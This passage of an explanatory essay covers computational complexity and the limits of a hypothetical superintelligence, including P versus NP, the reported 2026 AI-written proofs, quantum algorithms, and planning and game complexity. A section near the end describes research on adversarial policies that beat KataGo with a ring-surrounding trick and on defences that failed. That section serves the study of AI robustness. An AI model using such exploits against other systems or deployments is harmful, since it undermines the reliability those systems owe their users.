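Algorithmica is the hypothetical world in which P = NP, or something close enough to it, is true. If the algorithm for solving NP problems is practical, a superintelligence in that world could solve any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently.

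In Heuristica, P ≠ NP, but this would hardly matter because the teacher would need about as long to find a hard problem as the superintelligence would need to solve it. The superintelligence could plan, design and search for proofs almost as well as in Algorithmica, and it could read nearly all encrypted messages.

In Pessiland, the teacher can easily produce problems that a superintelligence couldn't solve, perhaps by drawing a large random network and asking for its biggest clique, but the teacher wouldn't know the answers either. Many useful problems would stay unsolved, and no cipher with a short key would be secure. A superintelligence could still forecast very well. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can predict data from any efficiently computable random process about as well as anyone could, at least on average.

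One-way functions let someone choose an answer first and build a hard problem around it. In Minicrypt, the scenario where these functions exist but public-key cryptography doesn't, people who already share a key can therefore keep secrets from a superintelligence, and they can sign messages that it can't forge. Two strangers can't agree on a secret key over a line that it taps, but they can in Cryptomania, the scenario where public-key cryptography is possible.

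Proving P ≠ NP would exclude only Algorithmica. Ruling out Heuristica as well would take a proof that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, they are also hard in typical cases. In 2006 Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan gave strong evidence that a broad class of reductions can't be used to prove this. So even if P ≠ NP, a superintelligence might be able to read everyone's encrypted messages, or it might be unable to break any well-designed cipher.

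Internet security relies on our living in Cryptomania, the world in which secure public-key cryptography is possible. The failure so far to break the main public-key schemes is evidence that we do. It is little evidence that everyday problems are hard, because Cryptomania requires only some hard distributions of instances. Everyday problems can be easy while ciphers remain secure, a combination that Lance Fortnow calls "Optiland". This is about the best that people could hope for, and a superintelligence would also benefit from everyday problems being easy.

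### Three barriers to a proof

Researchers have tried to prove P ≠ NP for more than fifty years and have shown that three families of methods can't do it.

The first barrier is *relativization*, which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found in 1975. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind in one step. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem, which runs each program and reverses its answer, still works if every program can use the same oracle. But P and NP become equal with an oracle for the hardest problems in PSPACE. They differ with an oracle that opens one of 2ⁿ closed boxes on request, because a computer can check a claim about which box holds a prize by opening that box, but may have to open them all to find the prize. A method that works the same way with every oracle therefore can't prove either answer to P versus NP.

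In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the *natural proofs* barrier. To show that a function needs large circuits, researchers usually look for a property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. If a computer could test for this property efficiently, it could also break ciphers, because ciphers have small circuits and the test would distinguish their output from random noise. So if sufficiently secure ciphers exist, no efficiently testable property of this kind can separate P from NP.

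Around 1990 theorists got past relativization for some problems by turning logical formulas into polynomials. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that these techniques can't settle P versus NP either, a barrier they called *algebrization*. Ryan Williams's method of using faster algorithms to prove limits on what circuits can compute avoids all three barriers, but so far it has mostly worked for restricted kinds of circuit.

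In a June 2026 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow used a made-up algorithm for cliques to explain why P ≠ NP is hard to prove. The algorithm computes numbers called eigenvalues from a network's table of links and checks whether two in prime-numbered positions are far apart. The method is absurd, but a proof of P ≠ NP must rule it out along with every other polynomial-time method, including those that don't search for anything. One reader replied that the proof that no program can solve the halting problem is short, even though it also covers every algorithm. Another answered that the halting proof is much easier because it sets no time limit.

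### What specialists expect

William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled theorists three times. The share who expected P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. In 2019, 12% expected P = NP, but 99% of those Gasarch counted as experts on the question expected P ≠ NP. The respondents chose to answer, so these aren't random samples. A consensus in this field can also be wrong, as the exponential time hypothesis appears to show.

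In June 2026 Fortnow predicted that nobody would settle P versus NP in his lifetime, "man or machine, separately or working together". He also complained that he couldn't get an AI to produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P, let alone the PCP theorem. Four months later OpenAI released Lean code that, by Xie's account, proves the PCP theorem. But Fortnow's complaint was about formalising known results, and his main point was that nobody has a viable approach to P versus NP.

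Specialists have since revised their estimates of which answer is true. According to a summary Twyman had Claude write in *Another AI Breakthrough*, Williams said after the ETH announcements that computer scientists should now give more weight to P = NP. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly still thinks the two classes differ. These accounts are second-hand and include no numbers.

After the results of late November, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). His view is compatible with Williams's, because unexpectedly fast algorithms make P = NP a little more plausible even as unexpectedly strong proofs of hardness make a proof of P ≠ NP seem closer.

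### The algebraic version of the question

The hardness result that most impressed people was about a close relative of P versus NP, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979 for polynomials, expressions built by adding and multiplying. The class *VP* contains families of polynomials of moderate degree that are computable with few additions and multiplications. *VNP* also allows sums of exponentially many such polynomials, one for each setting of some true-or-false variables. Valiant conjectured that VNP is larger than VP.

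The standard example is the *permanent*. For a 2-by-2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both use one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant subtracts half of the products instead of adding them all. A 13-by-13 table has more than six billion products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

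The minus signs in the determinant's formula make a shortcut possible. Subtracting one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can turn most entries into zeros and finish in about n³ steps. The same subtraction can change the permanent. For example, a 2-by-2 table of 1s has a permanent of 2, but subtracting the first row from the second makes it 0. The best known general methods for computing the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps.

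Valiant proved that every problem in VNP translates into a permanent, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because there plus and minus are the same and the permanent is just the determinant. A proof that the permanent needs more than polynomially many operations would therefore prove the conjecture. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (October 2026) describes a weaker, already known result, which rules out polynomial-size circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the table grows.

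On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of the full conjecture, and OpenAI published a different one about six hours later, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and names Claude as its only author. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* summarises three of the paper's claims. The first is that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The second is that the same is true of a polynomial that adds up the courier's round trips, in every number system, including those where the permanent is easy. The third is that these limits also apply to circuits that only approximate the polynomials, however closely.

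### What has been checked

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean. Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines and, according to Root.cz, passed three independently written checkers. As with the ETH proofs, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claims. Anthropic said in its notes that no human mathematician had checked the proof.

Root.cz found no public record of a full human review, so it is too early to say what reviewers will find. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented, but he was reacting to the announcement. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture gives an idea of how long human review takes. Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks on that proof with Subhash Khot, Johan Håstad and others. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that her three-hour lecture in November didn't reach the part of the argument that shows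 unsolvable instances stay unsolvable.

### Why this does not settle P versus NP

An arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply. An ordinary program can also read a number's individual digits, compare numbers and do different things depending on the result, so it might have shortcuts that no arithmetic circuit has.

The known implication also goes from a claim about NP to VP ≠ VNP, not the other way around. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) explains it for circuits whose only built-in constants are 1 and −1. If VP and VNP were equal for such circuits, small ordinary circuits could solve every problem in *PP*, the class of questions like "do more than half of all settings satisfy this formula?" PP includes NP. So if some NP problem has no small circuits, which is a slightly stronger claim than P ≠ NP, then VP and VNP differ for these circuits. Proving VP ≠ VNP would confirm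 this consequence, but the claim about NP could still be false.

Counting solutions can also be much harder than finding one. If a table of drivers and vans has a 1 where the driver can handle the van and a 0 elsewhere, the table's permanent is the number of ways to give every driver a suitable van of their own. Computers can find one such assignment quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to count them all. So even a proof that ordinary programs can't count them quickly would leave P = NP possible.

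Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the new results may bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that finding one will probably require new approaches. Root.cz reports that several of the recent proofs share a framework based on the geometry of *tensors*, tables of numbers with more than two dimensions, which researchers could try on other problems.

If the proofs hold, a superintelligence can't compute large permanents exactly with a modest number of additions and multiplications, but it might need only an estimate. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time algorithm that uses random choices to estimate the permanent of any table without negative entries, to within 1% or any other chosen error. The algorithm can therefore estimate the number of ways to assign the drivers.

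## What quantum computers would add

Theorists define P and NP in terms of ordinary computers, but a superintelligence might also have quantum ones. Quantum computers can factor large numbers and simulate quantum matter in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do in general on ordinary machines. For most other hard problems, quantum computers offer only a modest known speed-up or none.

### Why a quantum computer doesn't simply try every answer

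An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit*, its quantum counterpart, has a number called an *amplitude* for each value, and amplitudes can be negative. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude.

One common operation turns a 0 into a qubit with an amplitude of 0.707 for each value, so a measurement would give either value with probability ½. It turns a 1 into a qubit with amplitudes of 0.707 for 0 and −0.707 for 1. If the computer starts with a 0 and applies the operation twice, there are two routes to each value. The two routes to 0 have amplitudes of 0.5 each, which add up to 1. The two routes to 1 have amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, so the qubit is certain to be 0. Two coin flips can't undo each other, because probabilities are never negative. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called *interference*, and quantum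 speed-ups depend on it.

A row of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and a quantum computer can apply a calculation to all of them in one pass. But a measurement returns only one string, and if all the amplitudes are the same size, measuring is no better than guessing. Aaronson writes at the top of his blog that quantum computers "won't solve hard problems instantly by just trying all solutions in parallel". To do better than guessing, a quantum algorithm must make the contributions to wrong answers' amplitudes cancel without knowing in advance which answers are wrong.

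*BQP* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. It contains P and lies inside PSPACE, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by adding up the contributions of every path the computation could take, one at a time, which takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. A proof that BQP is larger than P would therefore also prove that PSPACE is larger than P, which nobody has done.

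### Searching in the square root of the time

In 1996 Lov Grover devised a quantum algorithm for finding a prize in one of N closed boxes. With four boxes, each box starts with an amplitude of ½. The computer checks all of them in superposition and flips the sign of the prize box's amplitude, making it −½. A measurement at this point would still give each box with probability ¼. The computer then reflects every amplitude about the average, which is now ¼. The amplitudes of the empty boxes go from ½ to 0, and that of the prize box goes from −½ to 1, so a measurement is certain to find the prize.

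When the number of boxes, N, is large, each round at first adds about 2/√N to the prize's amplitude, and the amplitude gets close to 1 after about 0.785 × √N rounds. For a million boxes, that is about 785 rounds, while someone opening them one at a time would open 500,000 on average to find the prize.

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1997, without relying on any unproven assumption, that no quantum algorithm can find a prize hidden in one of N boxes with fewer than on the order of √N looks. Suppose an algorithm runs when all the boxes are empty. Each look spreads its amplitudes over the N boxes, and their squares add up to at most 1, so a typical box has an amplitude of about 1/√N or less. Placing a prize in that box changes the computer's state by at most about 2/√N per look, or 2T/√N after T looks. The computer can detect the prize only if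 the total change is substantial, so T must be at least on the order of √N.

To find a 128-bit AES key, Grover's algorithm needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds, each of which carries out an AES encryption. Qubits are fragile, so the machine must correct errors continuously. Designs for such machines often allow about 10 microseconds for each operation that must finish before the next can start. If each round takes only 100 of these operations in sequence, which is optimistic, the search would take about 460 million years.

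Adding machines speeds up a quantum search less than an ordinary one. If 100 quantum computers each search a hundredth of the keys, they finish only ten times sooner. Finishing within a year would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ quantum computers, compared with about 10²² ordinary processors testing a billion keys per second. The quantum method needs far fewer machines but remains infeasible. A 256-bit key raises the number of rounds to about 2¹²⁸.

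Grover's method also speeds up algorithms that are already faster than brute-force search. PPSZ solves 3-SAT in about 1.307ⁿ runs, and a quantum version needs only the square root of that, or 1.143ⁿ. With 10¹⁸ steps, this raises the largest feasible formula from 154 variables to 309. If the quantum computer is a million times slower and manages only 10¹² steps in the same time, it can still handle 206. For the courier's route, the best known quantum algorithm takes about 1.728ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ. Both quantum algorithms still take exponential time.

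### Factoring by finding a period

In 1994 Peter Shor found a much larger speed-up for factoring. His algorithm uses a repeating pattern in the remainders of powers. Dividing the powers of 12 by 55 leaves remainders of 12, 34, 23 and 1, which then repeat with a period of four. Because 12⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 55 divides 12⁴ − 1, which equals (12² − 1) × (12² + 1). Replacing 12² by its remainder, 34, shows that 55 also divides 33 × 35. Neither 33 nor 35 is a multiple of 55, so each must share one prime factor with 55. The largest number that divides both 33 and 55 is 11, and the largest that divides both 35 and 55 is 5.

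An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which may have hundreds of digits if the number to be factored is large. A quantum computer puts a huge range of exponents into superposition, calculates the remainder for each and measures the remainder. If the result is 23, only the exponents 3, 7, 11 and so on are left, but measuring them now would give one at random. Instead, the computer applies a *quantum Fourier transform*, which adds up the amplitudes for each possible frequency. At frequencies that match the spacing of four, the contributions reinforce one another, and at most others they cancel. A few measurements are usually enough to work out the period. If the period doesn't lead to the factors, the algorithm tries another number in place of 12.

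Shor's algorithm factors an n-bit number in roughly n³ steps on a quantum computer. It breaks RSA, and a variant breaks elliptic-curve schemes, which are also widely used. It doesn't break the lattice schemes replacing them, because nobody has found a period in lattice problems that the algorithm could exploit.

### How large a machine would have to be

Current qubits make an error roughly once in a thousand operations, so a machine running Shor's algorithm on a 2,048-bit RSA key must spread each reliable *logical* qubit over many physical ones and keep checking them for errors.

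In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the figure to under a million qubits running for less than a week, mainly through better arithmetic and denser storage of idle qubits. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum proposed a design that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits. Its error-correcting codes require connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on many kinds of hardware. The three estimates assume similar error rates, so the drop comes from better methods.

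Existing machines are still far smaller. A 2024 experiment on a Google chip with 105 qubits used nearly all of them to store a single logical qubit. Other chips have more than a thousand qubits, but that isn't enough if the qubits make too many errors. In August 2026, Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that error correction at scale was still in the future.

AI may help close the gap. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), Anthropic reported in October that Claude had designed quantum circuits better than the best published ones, almost without human help. Some needed at most a tenth of the resources. One cut the resources needed for the most demanding step of an optimisation algorithm by a factor of about 12. Claude designed another, for a calculation on elliptic curves, in a single 53-hour run.

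### Simulating quantum matter

The most natural use of a quantum computer is simulating other quantum systems, which Richard Feynman proposed in 1981. The state of a magnet with 50 atoms, each of which can point up or down, has 2⁵⁰ amplitudes. Storing them on a classical computer takes about 18 million gigabytes, and each extra atom doubles that. A quantum computer can represent each atom with one qubit. It divides time into short steps and, in each step, applies the interactions between pairs of atoms one after another.

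Ordinary computers can often avoid the exponential cost with good approximations, so quantum computers have the largest advantage on systems where those approximations fail. But quantum computers have limits too. They can efficiently simulate how a system changes from a known starting state, but chemists often want to find its lowest-energy state. Alexei Kitaev showed in 1999 that finding the lowest energy is, in general, as hard as any problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP.

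Aaronson's August post also mentions a simulation in which a team mainly from IBM and the start-up Qedma used 74 qubits to follow a quantum system under repeated pulses. The team claimed to have outperformed ordinary computers. Aaronson thinks that, barring a breakthrough in complexity theory, quantum advantage is established but its usefulness is still in question. A commenter named Dan objected that specialists in ordinary simulation had paid little attention to this problem, and added that a toaster also simulates the toasting of bread better than a supercomputer can. His caution has some precedent, since ordinary computers reproduced a much-publicised IBM experiment of 2023 within weeks.

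Some quantum speed-ups would hold even if ordinary simulation methods improved. SciTechDaily's *Quantum Computers Just Reached the Holy Grail* (2025) describes an experiment in which Daniel Lidar's team used two 127-qubit IBM processors to solve a version of *Simon's problem*. In this problem, a black box gives the same output for any two inputs that differ by a secret string, and the solver must find the string. Theorists have proved how many queries to the box an ordinary computer needs, and the quantum computer's advantage over that number grew exponentially with the size of the problem. But someone has to build the secret into the box first, so the experiment is little evidence of an advantage on practical problems.

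### Optimisation and speed-ups that disappeared

Planning and design, which often involve optimization, would matter more to a superintelligence than Simon's problem. One recent proposal for optimization is *decoded quantum interferometry*, which Stephen Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses interference to make good answers more likely, but this requires solving a second problem, equivalent to correcting errors in a coded message. It therefore works best when there is a fast way to correct those errors.

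The main example in "Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry" is a polynomial-fitting problem. Each of many points has a list of allowed values, containing half of all possible values. The polynomial has one adjustable coefficient for every ten points, and the task is to make it take an allowed value at as many points as possible. An ordinary computer can pick allowed values at a tenth of the points and fit a polynomial through them. By chance, the polynomial also takes allowed values at about half of the remaining points, for a total of 55%. The paper's quantum method reaches about 72%, more than any known polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. On the less algebraic problems in the paper, specialised ordinary algorithms did at least as well.

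An older proposal, the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA), repeats a few simple operations on linked variables. With few repetitions, each variable's value depends only on the variables near it. Farhi, Gamarnik and Gutmann showed in 2020 that QAOA then fails to find near-best independent sets in large random networks, because of the same overlap gap that stops local algorithms.

Better ordinary algorithms can also remove a quantum advantage. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known alternative. Two years later Ewin Tang, a student working with Aaronson, found an ordinary algorithm that wasn't exponentially slower. The quantum algorithm needed the customers' ratings in a data structure that allowed fast loading. Tang realised that the same structure let an ordinary computer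 sample ratings at random, choosing large ones more often. A modest sample is enough if most people's tastes follow a few patterns. Similar techniques then removed the exponential advantage of several other quantum algorithms for machine learning.

### Why NP-complete problems probably lie outside BQP

The theorem on closed boxes shows that a quantum computer can't solve 3-SAT in polynomial time by testing settings alone. A fast quantum algorithm would have to use the rules of the formula, and nobody has found a pattern in them that interference can exploit the way Shor's algorithm exploits periods.

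Factoring is unlikely to be NP-complete, so Shor's algorithm is weak evidence about the rest of NP. If factoring is posed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a number has a prime factor below 100, the complete list of the number's prime factors is a short proof of either answer. If a problem with short proofs for both answers were NP-complete, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short proof, which most theorists doubt.

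No one has proved that NP-complete problems lie outside BQP. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because BQP contains P. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) say only that these problems appear to be hard for both classical and quantum computers, despite decades of effort.

BQP may also contain problems outside NP. Aaronson introduced one candidate in 2009, *Forrelation*, the problem of determining how closely one function matches the Fourier transform of another. In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal used a problem of this type to show that, with a suitable oracle, quantum computers can solve problems outside the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class that extends NP by allowing any fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions. Quantum computers might therefore remain useful even if P = NP.

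### Quantum speed-ups need structure

Shor's and Simon's algorithms work on inputs with a hidden pattern that almost no random input has. A conjecture that Aaronson made in 2008 and later developed with Andris Ambainis would explain why they rely on such a pattern. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data by looking at exponentially less of the data than a classical computer would need to.

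On 6 November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Turturean (2026) states that instances of a non-public Anthropic model produced the approach and the proof, using a research system he had built at PSI. Infobae reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run.

The conjecture is about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2T. A bit's *influence* measures how much that chance changes, on average, when the bit flips. The conjecture says that unless the chance is nearly the same for almost every input, at least one bit has substantial influence. If so, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, fix its value and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. It can then estimate the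 quantum algorithm's chance of answering "yes".

The proof gives every possible input a set of weights, one for each bit. Flipping any group of bits changes the polynomial's value by at most the group's total weight. Earlier researchers had shown that, for a polynomial of degree d, the weights can be chosen to add up to at most about d² for each input. Turturean's new inequality shows that when these totals are small, the influence can't be spread thinly over all the bits. All earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially as the degree grew.

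Turturean calculates that an ordinary algorithm needs to read at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ bits, where T is the number of quantum looks, to estimate the quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" to within ε on all but a share δ of inputs. For ten looks, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 7 × 10³⁴ bits. Because the bound is polynomial in T, the theorem rules out an exponential advantage, but it does not guarantee a practical simulation.

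Blanc and colleagues note that the theorem would be false for *search problems*, which ask for a solution instead of a "yes" or "no". Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem on random data with an exponential quantum advantage. The theorem also concerns only how many bits an algorithm reads, not how long it then computes. A computer can read a whole 3-SAT formula quickly, so the theorem places no limit on how fast a quantum computer could solve random formulas.

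### Who has checked the proof

The Lean proof assistant has accepted the main theorem, and Infobae reports that two independent implementations repeated the check. As of 7 November the paper had not been peer reviewed. Human scrutiny matters here because Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019 and later withdrew it. At the time, Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that their paper looked clear and approachable but that he hadn't yet studied it carefully.

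This time specialists responded within days. Blanc and three colleagues from MIT and Stanford, who had proved a special case in August, worked through the argument and published their own exposition on 10 November. They used Anthropic's public models and took no money from Anthropic or PSI. The same day, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) gave a proof a few pages long in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had worked on the problem for four months with ChatGPT's help but lacked a result they needed, which Turturean's inequality provided. They prove the part they need from scratch, so their paper is a partly independent check. Aaronson doesn't fully understand the proof but considers it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

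### Would quantum computers set off an intelligence explosion?

Some writers expect quantum computers to contribute to an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own intelligence. In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, Grabowska and Gunia (2024) trace this expectation from Nick Bostrom in 1998 to more recent work by Yampolskiy and others. As progress in conventional chips slows, quantum computers seem to offer a way to keep computing power growing exponentially.

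Grabowska and Gunia reply that quantum computers can't perform hypercomputation, partly because a measurement reveals very little of what the amplitudes describe. That is correct, but a superintelligence might not need hypercomputation, since nobody has shown that human intelligence does. Their better argument is that large quantum speed-ups exist only for particular problems, and there is no evidence that speeding up those problems would produce superintelligence.

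An AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, while a quantum computer that takes 10 microseconds per operation performs 10⁵ per second in sequence. By a rough calculation, a quantum computer with a Grover-type speed-up would catch up with one chip only on searches that take more than about 28 hours. If 10,000 chips shared the work, it would catch up only after about 30 years. Faster quantum hardware would shorten these times, but training a language model also involves reading trillions of words, and loading them into a quantum computer could cancel much of any speed-up.

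Grabowska and Gunia also wrote that no evidence showed AI algorithms were close to general intelligence. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make that claim harder to defend. But those systems ran on ordinary chips, so AI progress doesn't seem to depend on quantum computers.

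## Planning, games and strategy

An agent with a goal usually has to choose a sequence of actions, sometimes while others try to stop it. Some problems of this kind, such as deciding who wins at chess on an n-by-n board, are hard whether or not P = NP. Yet a program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion at standard chess.

### Plans too long to carry out

In *classical planning*, the planner knows the state of the world, every action has a definite effect and nobody interferes. A state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the parcel is on the truck". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it is taken, and effects, which are true afterwards. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal.

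A planning problem described by n true-or-false facts can have 2ⁿ states, and even the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is easy to describe, but solving it with 64 discs takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves.

Deciding whether a plan exists takes much less memory than writing it down. To check whether 1,024 steps can lead from A to B, a program can try every halfway state. For each one, it checks whether 512 steps lead there from A, then reuses the same memory to check whether 512 more lead to B. It splits each half the same way, so the problem is in PSPACE. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that every problem in PSPACE translates into it. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that this holds even if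 each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With at most one of each, planning is still NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP.

The PSPACE-hardness of planning depends on plans of exponential length, which no agent could carry out. If plans for a problem of size n are limited to n² steps, the problem is in NP, because checking a proposed plan takes only polynomial time.

Planning gets harder when the planner can't see the whole state. If each step brings one of two observations, 20 steps can produce about a million different histories, and a complete plan needs an action for each. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan of this kind is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited in advance.

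Two rescuers searching a building without a radio have a harder problem. Each one's best action depends on what the other is doing, which depends on things only the other has seen. A planner therefore has to choose all the instructions for both rescuers together, instead of working through one history at a time. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is complete for *NEXP*, which is like NP but allows exponentially long proofs. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can plan perfectly for every such team.

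A radio that instantly shared every observation would turn the team's problem back into one for a single planner, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out. Copies of an AI system might share what they observe more completely than people can, but only while they stay connected. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that even without a radio, some teams with definite goals can plan optimally in polynomial time when their members affect and observe separate parts of the world.

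### Chess on a board of any size

A plan against an opponent needs a reply to every possible move. Demaine and Hearn's *Playing Games with Algorithms* surveys complexity results for such games on boards of any size. Othello is PSPACE-complete, because each move fills a square and the game soon ends. Chess, checkers and Go under Japanese rules can last exponentially many moves and are EXPTIME-complete, so all three are provably outside P.

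Bläser and Czerner (2026) explain in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that small changes to the rules affect these results. Tournament chess allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If chess on larger boards has a similar rule, with a limit that grows polynomially with the size of the board, it is only PSPACE-complete, and nobody has proved that it takes exponential time.

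Forbidding repeated positions makes chess and checkers harder, because players must track the game's whole history. Both become complete for *EXPSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Chinese Go rules also forbid repetition, but the complexity of Go under those rules has been an open question for more than 40 years. Bläser and Czerner proved EXPSPACE-completeness for a version in which the input also includes a circuit that recognises the earlier positions.

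The theorem on chess also covers positions that may never occur in a game. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, who proved it, thought the positions in their proof would be hard to reach from any reasonable start.

Chess on an 8-by-8 board has a finite number of positions, roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴, so in principle a stored table of best moves would play perfectly. Nobody could build a table that large, but the theorem doesn't rule out a short program that also plays perfectly. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved a limit for logical sentences of 610 symbols, but nobody has proved anything comparable for ordinary chess.

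### Solving a game and playing it well

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three levels of solution. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if we know who should win from the start, *weakly solved* if we also have a practical strategy that guarantees this result, and *strongly solved* if we know the outcome of every position. Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, is ultra-weakly solved for every board size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy, since an extra piece never hurts in Hex. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but this argument doesn't show what it is.

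In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers and found that perfect play leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the proof took only about 10¹⁴ calculations. To prove that Black can at least draw, a program must consider every White move but needs only one good reply to each. If each side takes three turns, with ten options every turn, there are a million possible games, but the proof needs to cover only a thousand.

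Takizawa modified an existing program and found that Othello also ends in a draw with perfect play. The program estimated the outcome of positions early in the game. It then chose a set of positions with 36 empty squares that would together confirm a draw, and solved each of them exactly. Takizawa published the data and code so that others could check the claim.

| Game | Approximate size | Solved? | Best programs compared with people |
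|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ positions | weakly, in 2007 | perfect from the start |
| Othello | 10²⁸ positions | weakly, claimed in 2023 | far stronger |
| Two-player limit poker | 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points | very nearly, in 2015 | close to perfect |
| Chess | 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions | no | far stronger |
| Go | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions | no | far stronger |

As the last two rows show, a program can be far better than people at a game that nobody has solved.

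### How a program plays a game it can't solve

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with *tree search*. The network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves that have led to good results so far, or that the network likes and the search has rarely tried.
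2. On reaching a new position, ask the network who is likely to win.
3. Use this estimate to update the average result of every move on the way there.

Each repetition is a *visit*, and the program normally plays the move with the most visits. It learns by playing against itself. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves the network, which then improves the search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo is superhuman with just 64 visits per move.

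KataGo can ignore nearly all of Go's 10¹⁷⁰ positions because its network has learned patterns that usually show who is ahead. When those patterns are misleading, it can lose to a weak player.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and still won some games when KataGo used 10 million. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer.

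Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to the program's training. This stopped the original attacker, but a newly trained one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained KataGo through nine rounds against ever newer attackers. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, still won 81% of games at 512 visits. The third defence, a different kind of neural network, also lost to ring attacks.

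One attacker found a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeated positions then stops it from recapturing. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that the exact form of this rule almost never matters, so the network seems to have learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it does the ring weakness.

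These failures have little to do with the complexity of Go. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid the ring trap, so a program can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes they wouldn't. A superintelligence might have similar blind spots. But Wang's attackers could practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo and freely consult its network, and a superintelligence's opponents might not have that access.

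### Hidden choices

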